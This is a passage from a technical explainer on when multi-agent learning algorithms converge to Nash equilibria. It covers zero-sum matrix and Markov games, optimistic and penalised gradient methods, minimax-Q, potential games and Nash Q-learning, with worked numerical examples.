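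If no equilibrium uses every action, the players gradually abandon the actions that appear in no equilibrium and then circle among the rest. They settle only when the game has a single equilibrium and it is deterministic. Each player's average regret still falls in proportion to 1/t, which is faster than any method can guarantee in discrete time against an arbitrary opponent. A team that monitors only regret could not tell these cycles from convergence.

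*No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) proves a related result for the same family outside zero-sum games, also in continuous time and with any finite number of players and actions. It shows that only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable, meaning that play that starts close to the equilibrium stays close and eventually reaches it. The proof assumes that players give positive probability to all their best responses at equilibrium, which holds in almost all games. Earlier work had proved the converse, that strict equilibria are asymptotically stable.

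In Chicken, therefore, these learners can settle where one driver stays and the other leaves, but the equilibrium in which both randomise does not attract all nearby play. Matching pennies has no strict equilibrium where they could settle. This is a problem for robustness because the zero-sum guarantee often requires a randomised policy, and an agent at a strict equilibrium of a general-sum game can do very badly if its partner makes a mistake.

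The theorem doesn't rule out individual paths that reach a randomised equilibrium, and it doesn't apply to averages of past policies. It also covers only the standard updates. These updates do worse still in zero-sum games when their steps have finite size. Flokas and colleagues report a proof by Bailey and Piliouras that play then moves away from equilibrium.

### Averaging the policies

In the matching pennies run above, the policies at step 200 have a Nash gap of 0.73, but the averages of the 200 policies before it have a gap of 0.027. The averages are closer to equilibrium because each player's probability of choosing heads was above one half for about as long as it was below.

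No-regret learning makes this reliable in every two-player zero-sum game played once per round. Let the players use policies π₁ᵗ and π₂ᵗ in round t, for T rounds, and let A₁ and A₂ be the averages of those policies. Write V for the first player's payoff and W for its total payoff over all rounds. The first player's total regret R₁ is what the best fixed policy would have added to W:

R₁ = max Σₜ V(π₁, π₂ᵗ) − W, over all policies π₁.

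Expected payoff is linear in the opponent's probabilities, so the sum equals T · V(π₁, A₂). Hence

max V(π₁, A₂) = (W + R₁)/T.

The second player receives −V, and the same steps give

min V(A₁, π₂) = (W − R₂)/T.

The Nash gap of the average policies is the difference between the left-hand sides:

Gap(A₁, A₂) = (R₁ + R₂)/T.

Any upper bound on the two regrets thus gives an upper bound on the gap. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves the same equality for networks of pairwise games whose payoffs sum to zero. Standard methods keep regret within a constant multiple of √T against any opponent, so the gap shrinks like 1/√T.

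The earliest method of this kind is fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the other's average play so far. George Brown proposed it in 1951, and Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the averages converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

Suppose both players of matching pennies use fictitious play, start with heads and, when indifferent, repeat their last choice. The matching player then shows heads three times and tails ten times before returning to heads, and the runs keep getting longer. An opponent who knows the rule can predict every move and win every round, so fictitious play has no regret guarantee against arbitrary opponents. It also doesn't always converge outside zero-sum games, as Shapley showed in 1964 with a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which it can cycle forever.

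Policies are easy to average when they are short lists of probabilities, but *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) calls deep neural networks "inherently difficult to time-average". Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their policies. For example, a network with a single weight w might show heads with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). If two versions show heads with probabilities 0.5 and 0.99, the average policy shows heads with probability 0.745, but a network with the average weight shows heads with probability 0.91.

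A team can store old networks and draw one at random before each game, or train a second network to imitate past behaviour. Both methods need extra memory. Perolat and colleagues point out that Neural Fictitious Self-Play, which uses the second method, kept two data sets, one 600 times and the other 2,000 times the size of the game.

For games small enough that players can average their policies, Cai and colleagues made the players' current policies converge as well. Each player runs an ordinary learning method internally but plays the running average of that method's policies. Because payoffs are linear, the player can subtract the contribution of earlier rounds from the payoffs it observes to calculate how each action would have done against the others' newest internal policies. It passes the results to the internal method, which learns as if everyone had played their internal policies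 directly.

The subtraction gives wrong numbers if another player isn't using the same scheme. Cai and colleagues therefore suggest that each player track its own regret and switch to a standard no-regret method if the regret grows faster than it could when everyone cooperates. The player then keeps a regret guarantee against an uncooperative opponent but loses convergence of the current policies.

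### Looking one step ahead

The outward drift comes from using a gradient that is out of date by the time the step ends. The extragradient method corrects for this with a trial step. Both players work out where an ordinary gradient step would take them, measure the gradients there, and apply those gradients from their original positions. In matching pennies the trial step leads to x + ηy and y − ηx, so the actual step is

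x′ = x + η(y − ηx) = (1 − η²)x + ηy

y′ = y − η(x + ηy) = (1 − η²)y − ηx.

The squared distance is now multiplied by

(1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴,

which is below 1 for any η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1 the factor is 0.9901, and 200 steps reduce the distance from 0.2 to about 0.074, where ordinary steps raised it to 0.54.

A trial step requires two rounds of gradient measurements, and both players must make it together. The optimistic gradient method avoids this by extrapolating from the previous round. It doubles the latest gradient and subtracts the one before:

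x′ = x + 2ηy − ηy₋

y′ = y − 2ηx + ηx₋,

where x₋ and y₋ are the previous positions. With η = 0.1, the squared distance again ends up shrinking by about 1 per cent a step. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) traces the extragradient method to Korpelevich in 1976 and the optimistic one to Popov in 1980.

*A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* (Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2019) explains both methods as approximations of an ideal step that uses the gradient at the point where the step ends. In matching pennies, the ideal step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1/(1 + η²) = 1 − η² + η⁴ − η⁶ + …, and the extragradient step multiplies it by the first three terms of that series, 1 − η² + η⁴. The ideal step usually takes too much computation, because the players must solve for its endpoint before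 they can move. For payoffs like xy in many dimensions, with no limits on the policies, Mokhtari and colleagues prove that both approximations converge at a linear rate if the payoff matrix is square and invertible.

In real games, strategies are constrained because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. Cai and colleagues report that in such games the last-iterate gap of both methods shrinks like 1/√T in the worst case, though for any particular game the optimistic method eventually converges at a linear rate, which depends on the game and can be very slow.

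The speed of convergence depends on the update rule. Optimistic multiplicative weights applies the same idea by counting the latest payoffs twice. The gap of its average policies shrinks like 1/T. Its current policies also converge when the equilibrium is unique, but Cai and colleagues cite a proof that this can take arbitrarily long, even among games of the same size. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) notes that the hard examples need only two actions per player. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) mentions an extragradient form of multiplicative weights whose current policies converge at a linear rate in two-player zero-sum games.

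Optimistic multiplicative weights is a no-regret method, and it can settle at a randomised equilibrium. The instability that Flokas and colleagues proved therefore applies to the standard updates, not to all no-regret learning.

### Adding a penalty to the payoffs

Another remedy changes the game. Suppose each player of matching pennies loses an extra (τ/2) times the square of its own deviation from even odds. The gradient steps become

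x′ = x + η(y − τx) and y′ = y − η(x + τy),

and they multiply the squared distance by (1 − ητ)² + η². With η = 0.1, the pull inward overcomes the outward drift once τ exceeds about 0.05. At τ = η the steps are identical to the extragradient steps above.

This penalty is part of the payoffs, so it keeps acting however long training lasts. The penalty in follow the regularised leader affects only how a player turns scores into a policy, not the scores.

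The entropy penalty pulls play towards even odds, which are the equilibrium in matching pennies but not always in other games. Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with a biased version of matching pennies in which the matching player wins 10 instead of 1 when both show tails. At equilibrium, both players show heads with probability 11/13, about 0.846, and the game's value to the matching player is about 0.69. With a penalty weight of 1, the matching player settles on showing heads with probability 0.675. An opponent who always shows heads then limits the matching player's expected payoff to 0.35, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.34. With a weight of 0.1, the probability is 0.832 and the exploitability is 0.03.

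The entropy of a mixture of d actions always lies between 0 and ln d, so at the shifted equilibrium no player can gain more than τ ln d in the original game by switching. A team can therefore choose τ according to the largest such gain, or gap, it will accept. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) does this for a class of games with many states, combining the penalty with optimistic steps. Reaching a gap of ε takes a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/ε.

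With a fixed weight, the policies approach the shifted equilibrium however long training continues. Reducing the weight during training removes the shift but also weakens the pull toward equilibrium. For one such schedule, Cai and colleagues put the last-iterate convergence rate at about T^(−1/4) over T rounds, so making the gap to equilibrium ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many rounds.

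Perolat and colleagues keep the penalty's weight fixed and change the reference policies it pulls players towards. They start with uniform play as the reference, let play settle, then make the resulting policies the new reference and repeat. They prove that the sequence of policies converges to an equilibrium of the original game, without the penalty. They also used this method to build a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for games with hidden information.

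A measure of distance to the equilibrium falls at every stage, but exploitability can rise. In the biased game with weight 1, the matching player's chance of playing heads after the first three stages is 0.675, 0.835 and 0.879, and its exploitability is 0.34, 0.02 and 0.36. The third policy is closer to equilibrium than the first, but it plays tails too rarely, which an opponent can exploit heavily in this game. A team that stops after a few stages should therefore measure exploitability as well.

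Most of these results assume that a player sees the payoff every action would have earned. An agent learning by trial and error sees only the payoff of the action it took, and must estimate the others from noisy samples. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) cites a last-iterate rate of about T^(−1/4) for matrix games under this restriction, again achieved with a penalty, and proves a similar rate for games with many states.

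## When is convergence proved for two agents with opposed interests?

Most of the results in the previous section concern a single matrix game that the players repeat. In a Markov game, the players' actions also affect the next state, so the payoff of an action depends on how both will play later. The matrix game they face in each state therefore keeps changing as they learn. Researchers have still proved convergence in two-player zero-sum Markov games, first for players who know the rules, and later for players who see only the state and their own actions and rewards.

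### Shapley's operator

Suppose w(s) is a guess of what the game is worth to the first player from state s. The decision in state s then becomes a one-shot game with the payoff matrix

M(s, w)[a, b] = R(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) w(s′), summed over the next states s′,

where a and b are the two players' actions and R is the first player's expected reward. Shapley's operator T replaces the guess for each state with the value of that state's matrix game:

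(Tw)(s) = value of M(s, w).

In his 1953 paper on Markov games, Shapley solved them by applying this operator repeatedly. To see why this works, take two guesses, w and w′, that differ by at most d in any state. The entries of their matrices differ by at most γd, because the guesses enter only through the second term, which carries the factor γ. A policy that secures some payoff in one matrix game secures at least that payoff minus γd in the other. The values therefore also differ by at most γd:

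max |Tw − Tw′| ≤ γ max |w − w′|, over all states.

With γ = 0.9, each application of T removes at least a tenth of the remaining error, so repeated application converges to a guess v that T leaves unchanged. There is only one such guess, because the distance d between any two would satisfy d ≤ γd, so d must be zero.

For each state s, this v(s) is the value of the game starting from s. If the first player uses an optimal mixture for M(s, v) in every state, its expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state is at least v(s), whatever the opponent does. Applying this bound at every later step shows that the first player's expected total discounted reward is at least v(s). By the same argument, the second player can keep that total to at most v(s) with its own optimal mixtures, so the two players' mixtures form an equilibrium.

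For example, change matching pennies so that the matching player wins 1 if both show heads and 2 if both show tails, and the game then ends. If the sides differ, nobody pays and they play again, with γ = 0.9. If a replay is worth w, the matrix has 1 and 2 on its diagonal and 0.9w in the other two cells. Starting from w = 0, the operator gives:

| Guess w | Each player's equilibrium chance of heads | New guess Tw |
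|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.667 | 0.778 | 0.911 |
| 0.911 | 0.868 | 0.976 |
| 0.976 | 0.902 | 0.988 |
| 0.988 | 0.909 | 0.990 |

The value of the game is about 0.990, and at equilibrium each player shows heads about 91 per cent of the time. A player who ignored replays would show heads only two-thirds of the time. The right behaviour in a state therefore changes as estimates of later payoffs improve, so learners have to keep adjusting their strategies.

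Zhang bounds the Nash gap when the estimates and the policies are both slightly wrong. With rewards between 0 and 1 and values rescaled to the same range, the Nash gap is at most 2/(1 − γ)² times the sum of two errors: the distance between w and Tw, and the largest gap in any state's matrix game. With γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 200, so if each error is 0.001, the bound allows a Nash gap of up to 0.4 in a game whose total payoffs run from 0 to 10.

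### Learning the values from samples

Shapley's method requires the rewards and transition probabilities. Michael Littman's minimax-Q (1994) learns without them, by keeping an estimate Q(s, a, b) for each state and pair of actions. When the players take actions a and b in state s, receive reward r and arrive in state s′, it makes the update

Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, b) + α [ r + γ · value of Q(s′) ],

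where Q(s′) is the matrix of estimates for the next state and α is the step size. The bracket is a noisy sample of one entry of Shapley's matrix.

Szepesvári and Littman proved in 1999 that minimax-Q converges under suitable conditions. With finitely many states and actions, the standard conditions are that every pair of actions occurs infinitely often in every state, and that the step sizes for each Q-table entry have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite sum, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The infinite sum lets the learner overcome any initial error, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise average out.

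The opponent must keep trying every action, and the learner must see which actions it takes, but the opponent doesn't have to run minimax-Q. If the opponent avoids an action during training, the learner may be unprotected against it later. Suppose that in the replay game every estimate starts at 2, the most the game can pay, and the opponent shows only heads. The estimates for tails never change, so tails looks like a poor choice for the opponent. The learner settles on always showing heads, which it estimates to be worth 1. If the opponent then switches to tails, the sides never match and the learner gets 0 instead of 0.990.

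### Letting one player learn much more slowly

In independent learning the players don't see each other's actions, so they can't fill in a table of action pairs. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) studies players who each keep a table of their own action probabilities in each state. After each episode, a player multiplies its total reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the actions it took, and moves its policy in the direction of the product. On average, this product equals the gradient of the player's expected payoff.

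At equal speeds these updates can cycle, as they do in matching pennies. Averaging past policies no longer solves the problem, because payoffs in a Markov game aren't linear in a player's probabilities. In the replay game, if the players show heads with probabilities p and q, the matching player's expected payoff is

[ pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q) ] / [ 1 − 0.9(p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q) ].

The denominator appears because a mismatch leads to another round. It invalidates a step in the previous section's no-regret proof, which replaced the average payoff against many policies with the payoff against their average.

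Daskalakis and colleagues make one player learn much more slowly than the other. The fast player then stays close to a best response, so the slow player in effect improves its worst-case payoff. In ordinary matching pennies, suppose the matching player starts by showing heads 60 per cent of the time and takes steps of 0.00001, while the opponent starts at even odds and takes steps of 0.1. Within about 50 steps the opponent always shows tails, and over the next 20,000 or so the matching player drifts to even odds. From then on, the matching player's chance of heads stays between about 0.495 and 0.505, so its exploitability is at most about 0.01. The opponent keeps swinging between always heads and always tails, and at those extremes its exploitability is 1.

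This method depends on the slow player being able to improve whenever improvement is possible. Payoffs in Markov games can have a complicated shape, and gradient methods often get stuck at local optima. This doesn't happen to a player whose opponent is fixed, provided that it visits the relevant states. Let A(s, a) be the advantage of action a, which is how much the player gains by taking a once in state s and then returning to its current policy π. For any alternative policy π′,

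V(π′) − V(π) = Σ d′(s) π′(a | s) A(s, a), summed over states and actions,

where d′(s) is the expected number of visits to s under π′. The gradient predicts the gain from a small move towards π′ with the same formula, except that visits under π replace visits under π′. If π′ is better, some action must have a positive advantage in a state that π′ visits. The gradient therefore shows a way to improve if π visits that state too. Daskalakis and colleagues prove a version of this that also allows for exploration.

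Their theorem requires a game with finitely many states and actions and at least some fixed chance of ending at every step. Both players must sometimes take random actions. Training must also start often enough in the states that a best response would visit, since the number of episodes needed grows with the mismatch between the starting states and those visited. For an error of ε, the slow player's step size is proportional to ε^10.5 and the fast player's to ε^6. If ε = 0.1 and the constants of proportionality are equal, the slow player's step size is about 30,000 times smaller.

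The guarantee covers only the slow player, and it holds only on average over that player's policies during training, not for its final policy. To protect both roles, a team would have to train twice, swapping the speeds the second time. The players must also agree in advance on who learns slowly, which competing companies may have no reason to do.

### Equal speeds with a slow critic

The optimistic and extragradient methods from the previous section let both players learn at the same speed, but their usual convergence proofs don't apply here. One common proof requires that the update never points away from the equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues found a game with a single state that violates this condition. Extragradient still converged in their experiments, but they left proving this as an open problem.

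Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent in Infinite-horizon Competitive Markov Games*, run optimistic gradient steps in every state and add a critic that estimates each state's value. The critic averages new estimates with old ones, giving new estimates less weight as training goes on. With γ = 0.9, the hundredth estimate gets a weight of 0.175 and the ten-thousandth about 0.002. Each state's matrix game therefore changes slowly enough for the policies to follow it.

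With exact gradients, the squared distance between both players' current policies and the equilibria shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T updates. However, the theorem requires a tiny step size, at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and 100 states. The rate also depends on a constant of the game that can be arbitrarily small.

Players who know only their own rewards have to estimate the gradients. Wei and colleagues have the players hold their policies fixed for a while, collect samples in every state, and then update together. For this to work, they assume that the expected time to get from any state to any other is below some limit L, whatever stationary policies the two players use.

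Many familiar games don't meet this reachability condition. For example, two chess players can avoid a given position forever, even if a new game begins whenever one ends. The condition suits games in which chance moves the players through all the states, whatever they do.

### Rates when each player sees only its own rewards

According to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026), the best possible rate for such players in a matrix game over t rounds is t^(−1/2) for average policies. For current policies, it is t^(−1/3) in expectation and t^(−1/4) with high probability. Making the gap ten times smaller therefore takes about 100, 1,000 or 10,000 times as many rounds, respectively. Current policies converge more slowly because players who see only their own rewards must keep trying inferior actions to estimate their payoffs,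 and these trials are part of the current policy. With exact payoffs, an optimistic method's current policies can converge faster than their averages, as *The Harder Path* (2026) notes.

For Markov games, *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) removes the need to update in step or to know L beforehand. It adds an entropy penalty to the policy updates and still assumes the reachability condition. The gap of the current policies shrinks like t^(−1/(9 + ν)), where ν can be any positive number, so reducing the gap tenfold takes more than a billion times as many rounds.

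Zhang improves this rate to t^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, under the same condition. The method leaves the value estimates unchanged until every state has come up at least once, so each policy gets an update before its matrix game changes. To keep the players exploring, the method uses a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. The penalty's weight falls more slowly while the value estimates are poor.

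The bound is proportional to

(A + B)(L + 1)^(1/4) / [ (1 − γ)^(9/4) (t + 1)^(1/4) ],

where A and B are the numbers of actions. With two actions each, L = 15 and γ = 0.9, and with the constant and logarithms set to 1, it takes about 400 million rounds to fall below 10, the largest gap possible in such a game. Play may converge much sooner, but the theorem doesn't promise it. The proof is also very new, and Zhang discloses using the language model GPT-6 Astra to assist with its calculations and check them.

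Without the reachability condition, Cai and colleagues prove a weaker result called path convergence, at a rate of t^(−1/10). It concerns the average gap in the states the players visit, calculated as if both would play an equilibrium from the next step on. Play in rarely visited states can remain poor, and after deployment a new opponent may steer the game towards those states.

An older method, Nash V-learning, can produce a near-equilibrium policy without the reachability condition, but Wei and colleagues point out that this policy depends on the history of play and that its size grows in proportion to the training time.

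Players who know the payoffs and transitions can converge much faster. In *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, Yorulmaz and Basar (2025) credit Yang and Ma with a 1/T rate of convergence to Nash equilibrium in zero-sum Markov games.

All these rates rely on opposed interests. For independent learners in discounted general-sum games, *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) proves convergence only to coarse correlated equilibria, which are weaker than Nash equilibria. In games of H steps with full feedback, the learners' error after T episodes shrinks like T^(−3/(3H + 1)), so the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with H. With ten steps, reducing the error tenfold takes about 20 billion times as many episodes. Discounting avoids this exponential growth by making distant steps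 matter less, but the paper also shows that no polynomial-time method can reach high accuracy if a standard conjecture about the difficulty of computing equilibria is true.

### Which proof needs which conditions

All the zero-sum proofs below require finitely many states and actions. None of them covers neural-network policies in a game as large as Go.

| Method | Exploration | Step sizes | What each player observes | Must both run it? | What converges |
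|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley's operator | None | None | All rewards and transition probabilities | No, it is a calculation | Values; error shrinks by γ each time |
| Minimax-Q | Every action pair in every state, infinitely often | Infinite sum, finite sum of squares | State, reward, both actions | No, but the opponent must try every action | Values, in the limit |
| Two-speed gradient (Daskalakis and colleagues) | Random actions; starts that cover the relevant states | One player far slower | State, own action and reward | Yes | Slow player's policies, on average |
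| Optimistic gradient with critic (Wei and colleagues) | Random actions; all states reachable | Tiny and constant for policies, falling for values | State, own action and reward | Yes, with joint updates | Current policies, t^(−1/8) |
| Entropy penalty (Cai and colleagues) | All states reachable | Falling on a fixed schedule | State, own action and reward | Yes | Current policies, t^(−1/(9 + ν)) |
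| Entropy penalty with exploration bonus (Cai and colleagues) | Bonus for rarely visited states | Chosen for a target accuracy | State, own action and reward | Yes | Play in visited states, t^(−1/10) |
| Adaptive penalty (Zhang) | Minimum probability for every action; all states reachable | Set from the value estimates | State, own action and reward | Yes | Current policies, t^(−1/4) |

The t^(−1/8) for Wei and colleagues is Zhang's conversion of their result into a Nash gap.

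### When the opponent ignores the algorithm

The convergence theorems assume that both agents follow the algorithm during training. If the opponent departs from it, some methods still guarantee that the learner approaches a best response, provided the opponent's policy converges. Wei and colleagues derive this for a fixed opponent from their convergence theorem. They move the randomness of the opponent's policy into the rules of the game, which leaves the opponent a single action in every state. An opponent with only one action can't depart from the algorithm, so the theorem applies, and the learner's equilibrium policy in the modified game is its best response in the original one. Zhang proves a similar result for any opponent whose policy converges.

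This guarantee can do harm when a team wants a robust agent, because a best response to one opponent may be easy for another to exploit. If an opponent in matching pennies mostly shows heads, a learner with this guarantee would move to always showing heads. Minimax-Q would instead learn to show heads and tails with equal probability, provided that the opponent showed tails often enough for the learner to estimate its payoffs.

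A method can also guarantee the learner's average payoff during training. Cai and colleagues note that their method for general Markov games inherits this guarantee from Nash V-learning. Against any opponent, the learner's average shortfall from the value of the game goes to zero, as it does for a no-regret learner in a repeated matrix game.

It is much harder to guarantee that a learner will exploit a weak opponent. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock for the first half of the games and paper for the second. Equilibrium play breaks even on average, while always playing paper wins half the games and draws the rest. No-regret methods can exploit such an opponent in a matrix game. In Markov games, however, a learner cannot in general nearly match the best fixed policy in hindsight unless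 the number of episodes grows exponentially with episode length.

Their proof uses an opponent who remembers the whole episode and whose actions determine the next state. Such an opponent can act like a combination lock. The learner enters one of two digits at each step, gets no sign of whether they are right until the end, and receives a reward only if the whole sequence is correct. With 30 steps there are about a billion sequences to try, even though the game has only a few states and actions and the opponent never changes its policy.

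Liu and colleagues prove a similar bound for opponents without memory that randomly draw one of a few unknown policies for each episode. If the opponent reveals its policy after every episode, the learner can keep its regret against the best fixed memoryless policy proportional to √K over K episodes. But finding a method that does this in reasonable computing time remains hard, even if the learner knows the rules of the game and the opponent draws from a small known set of policies.

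*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) proves regret bounds against opponents that adapt to the learner, provided they have limited memory and their responses are sufficiently consistent. The bounds depend on the smallest positive probability of visiting a state, because the learner must find out how the opponent responds in that state while also looking for a good policy. The paper leaves open whether any method can avoid this dependence.

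## When is convergence proved for teams and larger groups?

The proofs in the previous section cover two agents with opposed interests. They do not cover warehouse robots, which have largely the same goal, or markets, which have far more than two traders. No known method efficiently reaches a Nash equilibrium in all such games, so each convergence proof for them assumes a special structure.

### Games with a shared potential

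In a Markov potential game, one function Φ records every agent's gain from a change of its own policy. For every agent i, every state s and all policies,

Φ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

A team with identical rewards is the simplest case, because the team's common payoff can serve as Φ. The agents' rewards may also differ. Chicken, the game of two drivers on a collision course, has this potential:

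| | Second driver leaves | Second driver stays |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver leaves** | 0 | 1 |
| **First driver stays** | 1 | −1 |

If both drivers leave and the first switches to staying, its payoff rises from 6 to 7 and Φ rises from 0 to 1. If the second driver then stays too, its payoff falls from 2 to 0 and Φ falls from 1 to −1. The potential does not measure the drivers' total payoff, which is highest when both leave even though Φ is only 0 there.

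When only agent i's policy varies, Vᵢ and Φ differ by a constant, so they have the same gradient with respect to that policy. If all agents simultaneously take a gradient step on their own payoffs, the joint policy therefore takes a gradient step on Φ, even though no agent needs access to Φ.

Suppose both players of matching pennies win when the coins match. In the notation used earlier for that game, both payoffs are xy, and the steps become x′ = x + ηy and y′ = y + ηx. Only one sign has changed, but now

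x′ + y′ = (1 + η)(x + y) and x′ − y′ = (1 − η)(x − y).

The players' common leaning grows and their disagreement shrinks. If they start by showing heads 60 and 50 per cent of the time with η = 0.1, as in the earlier case that spiralled outward, both always show heads after 25 steps.

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, turned this observation into a convergence theorem for any number of agents. Each agent keeps a table of its own action probabilities, and all update simultaneously from any starting policies. With exact gradients and a step size of (1 − γ)³/(2nγA), at least one of the first T joint policies is an ε-Nash equilibrium, where

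T = 16 n γ D² S A Φₘₐₓ / [(1 − γ)⁵ ε²].

Here n is the number of agents, S the number of states, A the largest number of actions any agent has, and Φₘₐₓ a bound on the potential. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. The coefficient D is the largest ratio, over all policies and states, of how often a policy visits a state to how often training starts there.

The proof starts from the fact that no step of this size lowers Φ and that a long step raises it substantially. Because Φ has an upper limit, some step must be short, and following the gradient there yields almost no improvement. As the previous section explained, an agent facing fixed policies can't be stuck at a bad local optimum if it visits the relevant states, so no agent can gain much by changing its policy alone.

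If training never starts in a state that some policy can reach, D is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. The bound is large even with good coverage. For two agents with two actions each, ten equally likely starting states, γ = 0.9, D = 10, Φₘₐₓ = 10 and ε = 0.1, T is about 6 trillion.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the last policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium. A team with exact gradients can find one by checking the length of each step, since the proof shows that a step no longer than ε(1 − γ)/(2D√S) ends at an ε-Nash equilibrium. Agents who estimate gradients from experience need on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates, so making ε ten times smaller takes a million times as many. They must also take random actions now and then, because the gradient estimates become very noisy when some actions are rare.

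### Good convergence to a poor equilibrium

Gradient steps can stop at any equilibrium of a potential game, including one far below the maximum of Φ. Suppose five robots share a reward of 10 if all of them lift a heavy crate. Otherwise, they share a reward of 1 for each robot that collects a small item instead. If every robot starts by tossing a fair coin, lifting adds 10 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.625 to the expected reward, because the other four must also lift. Collecting adds 1. All five therefore become more likely to collect, and they end with a reward of 5. No robot gains by lifting alone, so this is an exact equilibrium, at half the best reward. To reach the better equilibrium, the robots would have to start with a chance of lifting above about 56 per cent.

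The potential doesn't protect an agent from the others' changes either. Leonardos and colleagues show that each agent's payoff splits into two parts,

Vᵢ(s; π) = Φ(s; π) + Uᵢ(s; π₋ᵢ),

where Uᵢ depends only on the other agents' policies. Agent i can't influence Uᵢ, so it has no effect on the agent's learning, and the definition places no limit on its size. In Chicken, at the equilibrium where the first driver stays and the second leaves, a second driver who stays by mistake loses 2 and costs the first driver 7.

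### Games that almost have a potential

Delivery robots may share a reward while each also pays for its own battery, and such private costs can destroy an exact potential. Maheshwari, Wu and Sastry (2024), in *Convergence of Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm in General-sum Markov Games*, therefore allow the two sides of the potential equation to differ by up to

κ ‖πᵢ′ − πᵢ‖,

where the second factor is the distance between agent i's two policies. A Markov potential game has κ = 0, and a larger κ means a worse fit.

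In Maheshwari and colleagues' method, each agent sees the state and its own reward, estimates the values of its own actions, and shifts its policy slightly towards the action that looks best. The policies change more and more slowly relative to the estimates. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that this process raises Φ whenever some agent could gain more than Z(κ + λ) by changing only its own policy. The constant Z depends on the game, and λ accounts for random exploration.

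Φ may fall while the joint policy is in the set where no agent could gain that much. The policies can therefore leave this set again, but Φ cannot drop below its lowest value in the set. The theorem guarantees only that Φ ends up at or above this level, and some joint policies far from equilibrium may also have Φ this high. If the game has finitely many equilibria, Φ varies smoothly enough and κ + λ is small enough, the policies stay within a fixed distance of a single equilibrium.

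Every finite Markov game has some κ, because one can set Φ to zero everywhere and take κ = r/(1 − γ)², where r is the largest absolute reward. But then all joint policies have the same potential, so the theorem excludes none of them.

A good fit may not be enough either. With two agents, ten states and γ = 0.9, Z is at least 179. If each robot's private cost is at most 0.001 a step, applying the same formula to the costs alone gives a κ of up to 0.1. The theorem then allows gains of about 18 in a game whose total payoffs run from −10 to 10. Learning may do much better in practice than this bound guarantees.

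The theorem also requires every state to be reachable from every other in a single step, whatever the agents do. Most physical tasks don't meet this condition, since a robot can't cross a warehouse in one step.

### Nash Q-learning

Junling Hu and Michael Wellman took another route in 2003 by extending minimax-Q to general-sum games. In Nash Q-learning, an agent keeps a table Qᵢ(s, a) for every agent i, with an entry for each state and joint action. The tables for a state form the payoff matrices of a one-shot game, called the stage game. After an action, the agent finds a Nash equilibrium of the stage game at the next state s′ and updates

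Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α [ rᵢ + γ · Nashᵢ(Q(s′)) ],

where Nashᵢ is agent i's payoff in that equilibrium. It must therefore observe everyone's actions and rewards. With ten agents and five actions each, every table has almost 10 million entries per state.

As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents the theorem, the tables converge to equilibrium values under the same exploration and step-size conditions as in minimax-Q, provided that one of two further conditions holds:

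- Every stage game met during learning has a global optimum, a joint policy that gives every agent its highest possible payoff.
- Every stage game met during learning has a saddle point, an equilibrium at which no agent is worse off if the others deviate.

The agents must also always use an equilibrium of that kind for their updates.

The proof needs these conditions so that small errors in the tables don't cause large errors in the values. At an ordinary equilibrium they can, as in the earlier game with a strict equilibrium at top-left, where one payoff changed by 0.02. An agent's payoff is the largest entry in its own table at a global optimum, and its security level in the stage game at a saddle point. If no entry changes by more than d, neither quantity changes by more than d. The factor γ then shrinks errors at each update, as it does for Shapley's operator. *Model and Reinforcement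 Learning for Markov Games with Risk Preferences* (2019) uses the same property to extend Nash Q-learning to risk-averse agents.

The condition holds automatically for two familiar classes of game. If agents share all rewards and start with equal tables, the tables stay equal and the largest entry is always a global optimum. In a two-player zero-sum game whose tables start as exact opposites, every stage game has a saddle point. The condition is restrictive in other games. When payoffs are random, two agents who each have two actions share a favourite outcome in one game out of four, while three agents who each have three actions do so in one out of 729. Chicken has neither a global optimum nor a saddle point. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets the condition because a player who defects is better off if the other stops defecting.

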